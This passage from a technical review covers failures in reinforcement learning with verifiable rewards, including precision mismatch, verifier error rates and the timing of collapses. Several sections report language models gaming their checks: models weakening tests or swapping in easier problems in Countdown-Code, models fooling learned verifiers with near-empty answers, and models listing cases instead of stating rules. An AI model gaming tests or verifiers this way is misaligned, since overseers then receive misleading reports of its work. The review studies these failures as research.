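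### Telling a mismatch from an exploit

In a reward exploit, the measured reward rises or stays high while the behaviour gets worse, whereas in the mismatch collapses the training reward fell, usually along with validation scores. A team that records only validation scores can't tell the two apart. NVIDIA's published curves for its eight runs show validation scores, entropy, length and KL divergence, but a training-reward curve covering the Codeforces drop would have been more useful for this purpose.

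For a more direct check, the team can use a saved checkpoint to run the same responses through both programs and compare the probabilities token by token, looking at the largest differences as well as the average. A large difference shows that a mismatch exists, but not that it caused the decline, since a policy that is already failing may produce text on which the programs' probabilities differ more. To test whether it did, the team can restart from before the decline with matching programs and the same reward. If the run stays stable, the mismatch was at least part of the problem. An exploit would continue after the software change and should fade only after the team changes the reward.

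The solvable-question test from Qi and colleagues helps distinguish a faulty update from a task that is too hard. It can't rule out an exploit, because a policy that exploited the checker would also score near 100%.

Another way to rule out an exploit is to use a reward that is almost impossible to compute incorrectly. Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues (2026), in *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL*, rewarded a small Qwen model for writing fewer tokens. Sampling in BF16 while training in 32-bit precision kept the run from converging. The reward function only counted tokens, so a wrongly graded answer couldn't have caused the failure.

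The mismatch doesn't explain every collapse that leaves the reward intact. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) points out that GRPO often collapses when models learn to use search tools, while PPO stays comparatively stable, and that the mismatch doesn't account for this difference. It attributes the collapse to a fall in the likelihood of both right and wrong responses, which starts early and reinforces itself. Possible causes of NVIDIA's Codeforces drop still include an outdated reference, a build-up in the optimiser state and a mismatch between the two programs. The hard reset changed the first two at once, and NVIDIA reported no measurement of the third.

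## Wrong answers that pass the checker

A verifier produces a false negative when it rejects a right answer and a false positive when it accepts a wrong one. False negatives mostly slow learning, because some correct answers go unrewarded. False positives reward wrong answers, which the policy can learn to repeat.

Suppose two of four rollouts are right, but the verifier can't parse the notation in one of them. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, and the unparsed solution gets an advantage of −0.58, the same as the wrong answers. The update makes its sound reasoning less likely, but it also discourages the notation, so the policy can recover the lost reward by writing its answers differently. Suppose instead that only one rollout is right and the verifier also accepts a wrong one. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, and both accepted answers get an advantage of +1, so the policy learns equally from each.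 If that kind of wrong answer is easier to produce than a right one, it may become more common.

### Making answers easier to check

Open mathematics recipes mostly tried to reduce false negatives. *DAPO* used a language model to rewrite questions whose answers were not integers, so that all 17,000 of its problems had integer answers. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, for example, the new question asked for a + b + c.

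Rewriting problems to have integer answers can create a few false positives. If the original answer is (3 + √5)/2, the new answer is 3 + 5 + 2 = 10, but a policy that wrongly derives (2 + √5)/3 also reports 10 and earns full reward. These coincidences vary from problem to problem, so they would be hard for a policy to exploit.

NVIDIA accepted an answer if either of two programs passed it. Compared with using one program, this can only lower the share of right answers rejected, because both programs have to reject an answer, but it can only raise the share of wrong answers accepted, because either program can pass one by mistake. The table shows the effect for two programs that each reject 14% of right answers and accept 1% of wrong ones, if their mistakes are independent.

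| Rule | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One program alone | 14% | 1% |
| Accept if either program passes the answer | 2% | 2% |
| Accept only if both programs pass it | 26% | 0.01% |

Real checking programs tend to fail on the same notation, so adding a second one usually helps less than it would if their failures were independent. If both failed on exactly the same answers, the second program would change nothing. Accepting an answer when either program marks it correct also lets the policy exploit a flaw in either one.

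### Rule-based and learned verifiers in mathematics

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), by a team that overlaps with the one behind SimpleRL-Zoo, measured how often verifiers make these mistakes. The team took 1,000 questions from each of four open training sets, collected two responses to each and had GPT-4o label all 8,000 responses. GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with human judgements on a separate check of 1,000 examples.

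When three common rule-based verifiers accepted an answer, it was right over 99% of the time. But they rejected 14% of right answers on average, and 22% on Skywork's harder questions. Typically, the rules failed to match equivalent answers, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". Stronger models had more of their right answers rejected because they solve problems whose answers are harder to compare.

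Huang and colleagues then added a small language model to recheck answers the rules rejected, so an answer passed if either check accepted it. This recovered about three more right answers in every hundred, and over 98% of accepted answers were still right. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO using the combined verifier and using rules alone. The combined verifier led to an average of 57.3% over six benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for rules alone, and further training didn't close the gap. False negatives can therefore do more than slow learning. A policy can change its notation, but it learns nothing from a question if the rules reject every natural way of writing the answer.

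To improve the second opinion, the team fine-tuned its small model on labelled examples. Of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, the fine-tuned model accepted 62%, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But during training the policy learned to exploit this verifier, which often accepted a nearly empty answer or a long stretch of meaningless text. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o graded responses to 1,000 training questions. At around iteration 450, the training reward jumped but GPT-4o's score did not, and that score fell steeply towards the end. The best checkpoint averaged 55.6%, barely above the result with the rules alone.

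Rewards in the rule-based run stayed in line with GPT-4o's grades throughout, as did those in the run with the original, less accurate small model. Yet that model was also easy to fool. When Huang and colleagues tested nearly empty answers directly, it accepted 23.6% of them and the fine-tuned model accepted 29.5%. They suggest that their policy wasn't strong enough to find the original model's weaknesses. The policy may also, by chance, never have sampled a trick that worked, which it must do at least once before it can learn the trick.

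Both of these verifiers write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, so text in the answer can steer that reasoning. A verifier that gave only a verdict accepted about 1% or less of the trick answers in each of six main categories. When the team used it in training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's and the run didn't collapse. The team recommends verdict-only verifiers when a task needs a learned verifier, although the evidence comes from one training run.

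### Listing cases instead of finding a rule

A program that parses every answer correctly can still check less than the task requires. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a general rule that explains which ones go east. For example, the rule might be that a train goes east if it carries a red car. The usual verifier checks only whether the answer labels the given trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains one by one.

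To tell real rules from lists of names, the researchers scored each answer twice, once on the original trains and once after renaming every train and car. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list fails. OpenAI's GPT-5 models and the open model Olmo 3, all trained with RLVR, produced such lists. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which the paper classes as models without RLVR, never did.

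Of the 498 lists, 458 came from the harder half of the 20 difficulty levels. More test-time compute also made the lists more common. GPT-5-mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some lists were made to look like a rule, but its conditions named particular cars.

These model families differ in many ways besides RLVR, so the comparison alone can't show that RLVR caused the behaviour. Helff and colleagues tested this more directly by training two copies of the same base model with Olmo 3's pipeline, changing only the verifier. Under the usual check, a gap between the two scores appeared partway through training and kept widening. When the reward came from the renamed trains, the gap stayed near zero. The behaviour is a reward exploit in the strict sense, because it didn't develop when a stricter check removed the incentive.

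### Countdown-Code and the effect of a few cheating examples

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied whether such habits begin in reinforcement learning or earlier. They turned the number game Countdown into a programming task. The model receives one file that states the problem and another that tests the solution, and it may edit both. It can earn the reward by solving the problem, weakening the test or replacing the problem with an easier one. Training rewards the model for passing the test and adds a small reward for format. A separate calculation, which training never uses, checks whether the model solved the original problem.

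The team first trained eight off-the-shelf models with reinforcement learning alone. Six learned to solve the task honestly. The other two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat without any previous examples, so the paper's summary that base models don't hack is too strong.

Next, the team added a common preparatory stage, fine-tuning the models on solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. It kept only the 15,599 solutions that passed the test. But o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer, and about 1.2% of the kept solutions, or roughly 190, had passed that way. The filter couldn't remove them because it relied on the same test.

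After this stage the models still almost never cheated. During reinforcement learning, with 32 problems per batch, several models learned to cheat within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had been honest without the preparation, reached a cheating rate of 80% to 90% during training. In the final test it cheated on 96% of problems when it always chose its most likely next token, and on 85% with ordinary sampling. Its ability to solve the original task declined at the same time.

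By contrast, Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated even after the same fine-tuning, and two smaller models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, cheated less than 20% of the time. In a further experiment, the team kept the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them cheating solutions. The small models began to cheat sooner when the share was larger. Llama-3.2-3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time at every share, so it had cheated less in the earlier experiment partly because it had seen so few cheating examples.

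The habit also carried over to other programming tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tailored its code to the visible tests in 3% of passing solutions before this training and 38% after. A language model classified the solutions, and its agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning kept cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of problems, the most of any condition. Penalising edits to the protected material during training also worked fairly well. Instructions not to cheat reduced cheating but damaged the model's honest performance, and the stricter version brought it to zero.

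These results matter for the open runs that started from imitators of DeepSeek-R1, because those imitators had learned from the outputs of a model trained against verifiers and could have inherited any shortcuts in them. In mathematics, though, the policy usually can't edit the reference answer, so the specific habit in Countdown-Code would earn no reward.

### A leaky test suite that did little measurable harm

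In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied false positives that nobody had planted. MBPP, a set of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and many wrong programs pass them. An extended version has about 105 per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 problems under each set of tests, with five random seeds and 400 steps per run. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the measurements and success criteria before seeing the results.

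The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But the model trained on the original tests was only 0.20 points worse on problems outside the training set, scored with the stricter tests. The upper confidence bound on that difference was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point limit that Zhang had set in advance.

This result doesn't rule out some harm. Both versions improved by only two or three points on held-out MBPP problems and by less on HumanEval, so a loss of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of the average gain. A longer run on a stronger model might show a clearer difference between the two.

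Zhang audited all 2,821 responses that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones, and found that about 48% were wrong programs. Most of the rest failed because of defects in the extended tests or technical problems such as time limits. But the share of rewarded responses that failed the extended tests barely changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last. It did not grow in a preregistered extension to 800 steps either.

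The untrained model already made the same mistakes. Before training, Zhang drew 16 solutions from it for each problem and recorded what share of those passing the original tests failed the extended ones. This share predicted where false positives would appear during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Fresh samples from untrained models also reproduced the typical wrong output on 9 of the 11 problems with the most persistent errors. Training seems to have preserved old mistakes without teaching the policy to find new ones. Two other small models gave similar results.

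### Do verifier errors matter?

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this kind of evidence. Some conclude that RLVR tolerates verifier errors and that any wrong answers the verifier accepts come from the starting model. Others conclude that training finds and amplifies the errors. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, point out that the studies behind these views don't identify what decides the outcome, because their setups are very different.

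The theoretical case for tolerance is clearest when errors are random. Suppose the verifier rejects a share n of right answers and accepts a share f of wrong ones, regardless of what the answers say. A policy with accuracy a then has an expected reward of

$$
a(1-n)+(1-a)f=f+a(1-n-f)
$$

With n at 14% and f at 1%, ten extra points of accuracy add 8.5 points of reward. With both rates at 30%, they still add four. Higher accuracy always raises reward as long as n + f is below 1. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same threshold for the full training dynamics. Checker errors mainly change how fast the policy learns when n + f is below 1, but wrong answers come to dominate when it is above 1.

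The argument depends on n and f staying fixed. If the verifier always accepts some recognisable kind of wrong answer, the policy can produce more of it, which raises f during training even if the error rate was low at the start. A policy that gives only that kind of answer earns a reward of 1 with an accuracy of 0.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, provide the main experimental evidence that training can tolerate checker errors. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP and corrupted the test results at random. With errors in up to 20% of groups, the average score stayed within one percentage point of the score with clean tests, and at 30% it was two points lower. The confidence interval at 20% extends to a loss of 2.9 points, so a moderate drop is still possible.

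The main kind of error in these experiments is also relatively mild. The program reverses every test result in a group at once, and whether it does so is randomized again each time the question appears. Reversing a whole group flips the sign of every advantage, so if 20% of groups are reversed, the average update keeps 0.8 − 0.2 = 60% of its strength and still points in the right direction. When the program corrupted 10% of individual rollouts instead, the final score was 0.863, versus 0.884 for clean training, though this comparison is based on only two seeds.

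Plesner and colleagues say that these experiments don't represent a verifier's persistent blind spots. Their runs with learned verifiers suggest that blind spots matter. When a 4-billion-parameter language model acted as the judge by predicting the test results, the policy's true score peaked at 0.704, compared with 0.900 for clean training, and then fell while the judge's reward rose. They didn't establish whether the policy was exploiting a specific weakness. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 0.871.

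### Random and systematic errors compared directly

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) compared random verifier errors with systematic ones on the same task. They trained two models to add and subtract decimals, using an exact verifier alongside the faulty one to measure true accuracy. With no verifier errors, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90% over 500 steps of 256 rollouts each.

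Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) report a second test in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain decisions made by access-control rules. A program can compute exactly which facts determined each decision, so they could degrade the verifier in seven ways and still score every explanation correctly. The table compares the main results of both papers with Zhang's.

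| Experiment | Verifier error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Egashira and colleagues | random mistakes | slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Egashira and colleagues | always rejects right answers written in English | slower learning |
| Egashira and colleagues | always accepts near misses | accuracy stops improving too early |
| Egashira and colleagues | always accepts responses with a word typical of code | accuracy collapses |
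| Arunkumar and colleagues | randomly misreads which facts an explanation cites | weaker learning |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | ignores irrelevant extra facts | true score falls below its starting value |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | can't tell some related facts apart | no clear harm |
| Zhang | tests miss particular wrong programs | no measurable harm in 400 steps |

Random errors slowed or weakened learning but didn't lead to gaming, because they don't give any kind of wrong answer a lasting advantage. Every case of gaming in the table involved a systematic error. But some systematic errors did little or no lasting damage, so the distinction explains only part of the dispute.

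A policy can learn to avoid a verifier's false negatives. When the verifier rejected correct answers written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and another model learned to write text that the language-identification program misclassified. Accuracy improved after a delay.

The effect of false positives depended on what else came with the rewarded behaviour. Egashira and colleagues tested a verifier that accepted any response with a particular polite opening. The policy learned to use the opening but kept solving the problems, and its accuracy stopped improving once nearly every response earned the reward. Rewarding a word typical of code did more harm because the policy began to write programs and make up their results.

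They measure this connection by averaging the true advantages of the responses that contain the rewarded feature. When those responses are usually worse than others, training tends to collapse if they are common at the start, but if they are rare, the accurate part of the reward makes them rarer still. A verifier with a lower error rate can do more damage. When the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it initially accepted fewer wrong answers than when it accepted them on both sides, but the policy ended up less accurate because the reward pushed it consistently in one direction.

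In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, the policy exploited a faulty verifier by padding its explanations with irrelevant facts. That verifier's score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact verifier raised the true score to an average of 0.871. The verifier that couldn't tell related facts apart did no clear harm, probably because it still usually ranked better explanations above worse ones. Before training, the team measured how often each verifier ranked the worse of two explanations higher and whether it tended to score too high. These measures and a short trial run predicted the kind of failure but not its size.

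Occasional exact checks can also help. When Egashira and colleagues used the exact verifier on one step in ten, policies that had stopped improving mostly recovered, but preventing the collapse required using it on every second step.

### How false positives spread between questions

A trick also works more widely in Countdown-Code than with MBPP's leaky tests. Weakening the test works on every Countdown-Code problem, while each weak set of tests in MBPP lets through its own wrong programs. Li and colleagues propose that this difference in reach determines whether training suppresses a mistake or amplifies it.

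A policy uses the same parameters for every question, so an update on one question changes its answers to others. Suppose the policy gives the same wrong answer to many questions, and the verifier accepts it in a share u of those cases. The average pass rate is V. Without division by the standard deviation, the answer gets an average advantage of 1 − V where the verifier accepts it and −V where it rejects it. If every question has the same pass rate and an equal influence on the shared parameters, the average push on the wrong answer is

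$$
u(1-V)-(1-u)V=u-V
$$

When 50% of all answers pass the checker, a type of wrong answer that passes 80% of the time has an average advantage (its own pass rate minus the overall pass rate) of +0.3, and one that passes 10% of the time has −0.4. When the overall pass rate rises to 90%, the first type's advantage falls to −0.1. The same mistake can therefore spread early in training and fade later.

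Li and colleagues tested the idea on a transformer with about 100,000 parameters and 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. The team varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer but kept the number of accepted errors constant. Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of what the verifier accepted. After training, they made up 2.5% when every problem had a different wrong answer and 16.0% when all the problems shared the same one.

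The second figure is uncertain because results varied widely between seeds, and the average rise is within the error. At a larger learning rate, the share of the universal wrong answer rose in all ten seeds, by an average of 60 percentage points. The pattern disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the model, which supports the explanation that shared parameters cause it.

When a verifier is repaired, it matters which errors are removed as well as how many. In one comparison, the team removed the same number of verifier errors in two ways, eliminating either a single wrong answer that passed on every problem or a set of unrelated errors. Removing the universal answer led to accuracy 8 points higher at the normal learning rate and 38 points higher at the larger one.

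The explanation fits Countdown-Code well but fits the leaky tests less well. The formula predicts that mistakes specific to one problem become rarer, but Zhang found that they held steady. Zhang's runs were short and the models improved little, so there may not have been enough learning to suppress these mistakes. Li and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis and haven't measured u on a full-sized language model.

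### What this means for open mathematics runs

A policy has fewer ways to game the reward in an ordinary mathematics run than in most of these testbeds. It can't edit the reference answer, and a program that compares numbers is hard to fool with wording. Khalifa and colleagues note that answer matching leaves no natural loophole in mathematics, which is partly why they built a programming task. They add that no one has yet studied naturally occurring reward hacking in mathematics pipelines.

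The best direct evidence is Huang and colleagues' run with a rule-based checker, in which the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's independent grades. This suggests that when rules are used to grade mathematics, rejected right answers are a larger problem than accepted wrong ones. However, the run covers only one 7-billion-parameter model and can't show what happens after several thousand steps. GPT-4o also compared only final answers, so it couldn't detect right answers that came from faulty reasoning.

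The testbeds are more relevant to runs that use learned verifiers or train on code. Skywork, DeepCoder and NVIDIA all included programming problems, where wrong programs can pass a limited set of tests. Zhang's results suggest that such errors may do little harm in a short run on a small model, but they don't rule out harm in longer runs or where one trick works on many problems.

Open groups seldom published an audit of the answers their verifiers accepted, and ordinary training records can't replace one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for records that contain no information about correctness beyond the verifier's verdicts. Two cases can have the same policy and verifier even though every accepted answer is right in one and some are wrong in the other. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so the updates, entropy and reward curves are also the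 same, and no analysis of those records can tell the cases apart.

Held-out benchmarks provide some of the missing information if a separate, reliable checker grades the answers. A policy that only fooled its training verifier couldn't have produced the large gains that open groups reported on AIME, where every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. But benchmark scores can rise even when the verifier accepts many wrong answers during training, as happened in Zhang's experiment.

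A basic audit would have taken little work. If a team checks 300 randomly chosen accepted answers and finds no mistakes, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted answers are wrong. The team would have to repeat the audit during training, because checking the fine-tuned verifier well before iteration 450 could have missed the exploit that later dominated the run.

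## When the failures appeared, compared across runs

Papers usually date a failure by training step, but one project's step can contain more than a hundred times as many rollouts as another's. *DAPO* plots its results against gradient updates and makes 16 in each round of sampling. NVIDIA made four per round in the long training run described in *Scaling Up RL*. Batches range from 8 questions in Logic-RL to 512 in DAPO. Logic-RL's 3,600 steps therefore covered 28,800 questions, about as many as 56 of DAPO's rounds.

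### What one step contains

Khatri and colleagues count each update on 768 rollouts as a step. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training NVIDIA's model with 512 rollouts per question, so each of their steps contains 65,536 rollouts. The table therefore converts steps into rollouts, leaving out those that dynamic sampling discards.

| Run | What counts as a step | Rollouts per step | Rollouts in 1,000 steps |
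|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | one update | 512 | 0.5 million |
| *DAPO* | one update | 512 | 0.5 million |
| Khatri and colleagues, smaller runs | one update | 768 | 0.8 million |
| Skywork's temperature comparison, by He and colleagues | one round, two updates | 1,024 | 1.0 million |
| JustRL, by He and colleagues | one round, four updates | 2,048 | 2.0 million |
| NVIDIA's run, with 16 rollouts per question | one round, four updates | 4,096 | 4.1 million |
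| *BroRL* | one round | 65,536 | 65.5 million |

JustRL's longer run used more rollouts than R1-Zero's run (9.0 million compared with 5.3 million), although it had fewer steps (4,380 compared with 10,400) and trained a far smaller model.

NVIDIA's step count is hard to interpret. *Scaling Up RL* refers to stable training over "hundreds of thousands of steps", but the JustRL team lists 2,450 for the same run, and Khatri and colleagues put it at about 2,000. The run took about 500 hours on 32 GPUs, so 2,450 rounds would have taken about 12 minutes each. At four updates per round, even 200,000 updates would have left only 36 seconds for each round. *BroRL* later measured 36.5 responses per second for the same model on twice as many GPUs, and at that speed the 4,096 responses in a round take nearly two minutes. The "hundreds of thousands" therefore can't be a count of either rounds or updates.

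Khatri and colleagues give the timing of their failures in GPU hours. Most of their smaller runs made about 1,000 updates in the first 1,500 hours. At that rate, their baseline had made about 2,300 updates when it broke down at 3,500 hours. This estimate is rough because updates take longer as responses grow.

### The failures in order of onset

In the table, the third column gives the length limit and the number of steps where they help to place the failure.

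| Run and starting model | Task | Limit and steps | Failure | Onset | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, 11 base models | mathematics, code | 2,400 updates | entropy collapse | mostly within 200 updates | restraining a few tokens |
| Skywork, by He and colleagues, 7B imitator | mathematics | 8K | finished responses became less accurate | first 100 steps | none needed |
| Skywork, 32B imitator | mathematics | 16K | entropy collapse at temperature 0.6 | within about 100 steps | temperature of 1.0 |
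| Countdown-Code, fine-tuned 7B model | number puzzles as code | – | cheating on the test | within 100 steps | removing cheating examples |
| INTELLECT-2, 32B reasoning models | mathematics, code | – | rising entropy, then collapse | after about 150 steps | capped ratios, smaller updates |
| VeXact comparison, 30B mixture-of-experts model | mathematics | – | training-inference mismatch | step 280 | matching programs |
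| Skywork, 32B imitator on DeepScaleR's data | mathematics | – | accuracy fell to its starting level | after 300 steps | different data |
| Gan and colleagues, reasoning model | mathematics | – | hidden thinking after the closing tag | mostly between steps 300 and 500 | length limit for each question |
| Huang and colleagues, 7B base model | mathematics | – | exploiting a learned verifier | about iteration 450 | verdict-only verifier |
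| Khatri and colleagues, 8B baseline | mathematics | 14K | rising truncation and lasting decline | about 2,300 updates | ScaleRL recipe |
| NVIDIA's 1.5B model, continued in *BroRL* | five subjects | 16K; 535 extra rounds | plateau and slight decline | between 225 and 535 extra rounds | 512 rollouts per question |
| Logic-RL, 7B model | logic puzzles | 3,600 steps | gaming the format | not reported | stricter tag rules |
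| *DAPO*, 32B base model | mathematics | 20K | entropy collapse | early; step not reported | clip-higher |
| *DAPO*, same model | mathematics | 20K | excessive length and gibberish | not reported | token-level loss |
| *DAPO*, same model | mathematics | 20K | instability from truncated responses | not reported | filtering, then a soft penalty |
| Dr. GRPO, 1.5B base model | mathematics | – | wrong answers kept getting longer | after reward gains slowed; step not reported | removing two divisions |
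| NVIDIA, 1.5B imitator | four subjects | 8K | sharp drop on Codeforces | when Run 1 continued; step not reported | hard reset |
| NVIDIA, same model | five subjects | 8K | repeated answers | Run 3, after new data; step not reported | penalty for not stopping |
| Khatri and colleagues, using GSPO | mathematics | – | sudden divergence | mid-training; step not reported | restart, on the 8B model only |
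| JustRL, by He and colleagues, two 1.5B imitators | mathematics | 15K; 4,380 and 3,440 steps | none seen | – | clip-higher from the start |

Entropy collapse and the effects of a tight length limit usually appeared in the first few hundred updates. The policy already gives some tokens higher probability than others and already produces some short responses, so training only has to make those tokens and responses more common.

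Exploits don't appear at a typical step, because a policy can't learn a trick until one of its rollouts contains it. If a trick occurs once in 10,000 rollouts, a run with 1,024 rollouts per step will sample it about once every ten steps, while a run with 65,536 will sample it six or seven times per step. The starting model also affects the timing. Countdown-Code's models learned to cheat within 100 steps after seeing a few examples, whereas the policy that fooled Huang and colleagues' verifier took about 450 steps.

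Failures after thousands of updates seem to depend on the recipe as well as the length of training. Khatri and colleagues' baseline broke down at about 3,500 GPU hours. A variant with an upper clip of 0.26 lasted about 5,000 hours, one with 32-bit precision in the output layer about 6,000, and one with a capped form of importance sampling about 7,000. The full ScaleRL recipe remained stable for 100,000 hours. If long training alone caused the breakdown, these changes wouldn't have postponed it so much.

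Other failures followed a change the team had made. NVIDIA's model began repeating its answers after the team added instruction-following data, and Skywork's 32B model declined on one dataset but did better on another. The step at which such a failure appeared mostly reflects when the team made the change.

Short runs also make early failures look more typical than they are. In their own account of ProRL v2, Hu, Liu and colleagues describe conventional training as a few hundred steps in one subject. A run of that length can show entropy collapse but not a failure that takes 2,000 updates to develop.

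### A dataset that failed on a larger model

The DeepScaleR problem set had worked well for training small models, including DeepScaleR's own and NVIDIA's. When Skywork (He et al.) trained an early version of its 32B model on the same set, AIME accuracy rose slightly, then fell sharply after 300 steps and eventually returned to its starting level. Skywork's own mixture, which added hard problems from other sources and used stricter filters for difficulty and quality, did better with the same settings and about the same number of steps.

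Faulty questions are one possible cause. Skywork's reviewers found questions such as "Which number is greater than 0.7", with no options to choose from, in one of the collections that DeepScaleR drew on. But wrong reference answers alone seem unlikely to be the cause. In a separate test, the Skywork team added hard problems with doubtful answers, and the results barely changed over 900 steps.

The questions may also have been too easy for a 32B model. In Skywork's own pool of mathematics problems, the 32B model answered 42.0% of the problems correctly in all 16 attempts, compared with 32.4% for the 7B model. Questions that a model always gets right provide no training signal, so a larger model learns from a smaller part of the same dataset. This could explain why progress stopped, but not why the model lost what it had gained, unless the remaining updates were noisy enough to make it worse.

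The published comparison shows only AIME accuracy. If the training reward kept rising during the decline, the policy was probably overfitting to its training questions or exploiting the verifier. If the reward fell too, a faulty update is more likely. *DAPO* found that the final training reward often had little correlation with validation accuracy, and attributed this to overfitting.

### JustRL's two stable runs

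*JustRL* reports training two models for longer than most of the runs in the table, with none of these collapses. The first run lasted 4,380 steps and started from the same 1.5B imitator of DeepSeek-R1 that NVIDIA had used. The second lasted 3,440 steps and started from OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, a stronger model that already scored 58.8% on AIME 2024. Each run took about 15 days on 32 GPUs.

Both runs used the same settings throughout. They had no KL penalty, entropy bonus, dynamic sampling or length penalty, and the length limit never changed. The only special measure was clip-higher, with an upper limit of 0.28. The questions came from DAPO's set of 17,000, so the longer run went through each one about 66 times.

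In the paper's detailed curves for the longer run, entropy stayed between 1.0 and 1.6 in the later steps, mostly between 1.2 and 1.4. The average reward rose from about −0.6 to 0.4. If right answers scored 1 and wrong ones −1, as in *DAPO*, training accuracy rose from about 20% to 70%. Responses averaged 7,000 to 8,000 tokens at first, fell to between 4,000 and 5,000 by step 1,000, and stayed in that range.

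JustRL calls this shortening natural because the reward had no explicit length penalty. But the run limited responses to 15,000 tokens, and a response that reached the limit without an answer would have counted as wrong. This puts some pressure on the policy to produce shorter responses, as it did at Skywork.

JustRL's results are close to those of NVIDIA's more complicated recipes. The table shows scores for models that began from the same imitator, with the JustRL team's estimates of total training tokens. ProRL-V2 is the model from NVIDIA's later recipe, and the BroRL estimate includes the ProRL-V2 training before it.

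| Model | Average of nine mathematics benchmarks | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Estimated token budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.7% | 29.9% | 22.4% | – |
| ProRL-V2 | 53.1% | 51.9% | 35.7% | 280 billion |
| BroRL | – | 57.5% | 36.9% | 680 billion |
| JustRL | 54.9% | 52.6% | 38.8% | 140 billion |

The second JustRL model's average score rose from 56.7% to 64.3%. QuestA, a method that gives the model partial solutions as hints, reached 63.8% from the same starting point using an estimated 2.4 times as much computation.

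These token budgets are upper limits, not measurements. They match a calculation that counts every rollout at the full length limit, but JustRL's responses averaged less than a third of that limit after the first 1,000 steps. The estimates also assume that dynamic sampling discarded half of the other models' rollouts. Without that assumption, ProRL-V2's budget would be about the same as JustRL's. The assumption is reasonable because *BroRL* reports that only 41% of samples were useful when training continued with NVIDIA's older recipe.

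JustRL also has an advantage in this comparison because it was trained only on mathematics. Mathematics made up about 40,000 of the 136,000 problems in NVIDIA's original run, and ProRL-V2 also covered five subjects. If a general model scores within two points of JustRL on mathematics, its training may have been just as effective.

BroRL's scores are harder to compare because the JustRL team copied them from published results, as NVIDIA had not released the model. BroRL scored 61.5% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, while ProRL-V2, the model it continued from, scored 67.8%. BroRL is unlikely to have lost six points there while gaining nearly six on AIME 2024. The JustRL team added a small language model to its grading to catch right answers that rules had rejected, and this may account for much of the gap.

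### Two additions that made JustRL worse

The JustRL team then tested two common additions, training each version for over 3,000 steps. The first version added DAPO's soft length penalty, applied to the last 4,000 tokens before the limit. The second kept that penalty and replaced the verifier with a more lenient one from DeepScaleR, which the team expected to reject fewer correct answers.

| Recipe | AIME 2024 | Entropy |
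|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | about 1.2 to 1.4 |
| With length penalty | levelled off at 50% | about 0.5 to 0.6 |
| With length penalty and lenient verifier | levelled off at 45% | about 0.5 to 0.6 |

The team attributes the first result to the penalty pushing the policy towards shorter responses before it had explored what worked. The lower entropy fits this explanation. But the scores separated only after about 2,000 steps. By then, responses in the original run had averaged 4,000 to 5,000 tokens for 1,000 steps, so few would have been long enough to incur the penalty. If the penalty caused the gap in scores, it probably acted early, by removing approaches that the policy would have needed later.

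Lower entropy may not have held the scores back. Skywork deliberately kept entropy near 0.2, well below the level that the JustRL team considers collapsed, and its model kept improving. Whether entropy rises or falls isn't a reliable sign either. *DAPO* found that a slow rise in entropy helped, JustRL's entropy stayed level, and Khatri and colleagues saw it fall in all their runs. Two of their runs had nearly identical entropy, yet the one with larger batches did much better on downstream tests.

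The team suggests two explanations for the verifier's effect. A strict verifier gives fewer perfect scores, which may provide a more varied learning signal. It may also force the policy to be precise, whereas a lenient verifier corrects the policy's mistakes.

To see how the first explanation could work, suppose all eight rollouts for a question are right, but the verifier rejects each with a probability of 14%, the average that Huang and colleagues measured for rule-based verifiers. The chance that it rejects at least one is 1 − 0.86⁸, or about 70%, so most such groups would produce an update. But those updates would train the policy on notation rather than mathematics. DAPO's questions also have integer answers, which should make such rejections much rarer than 14%.

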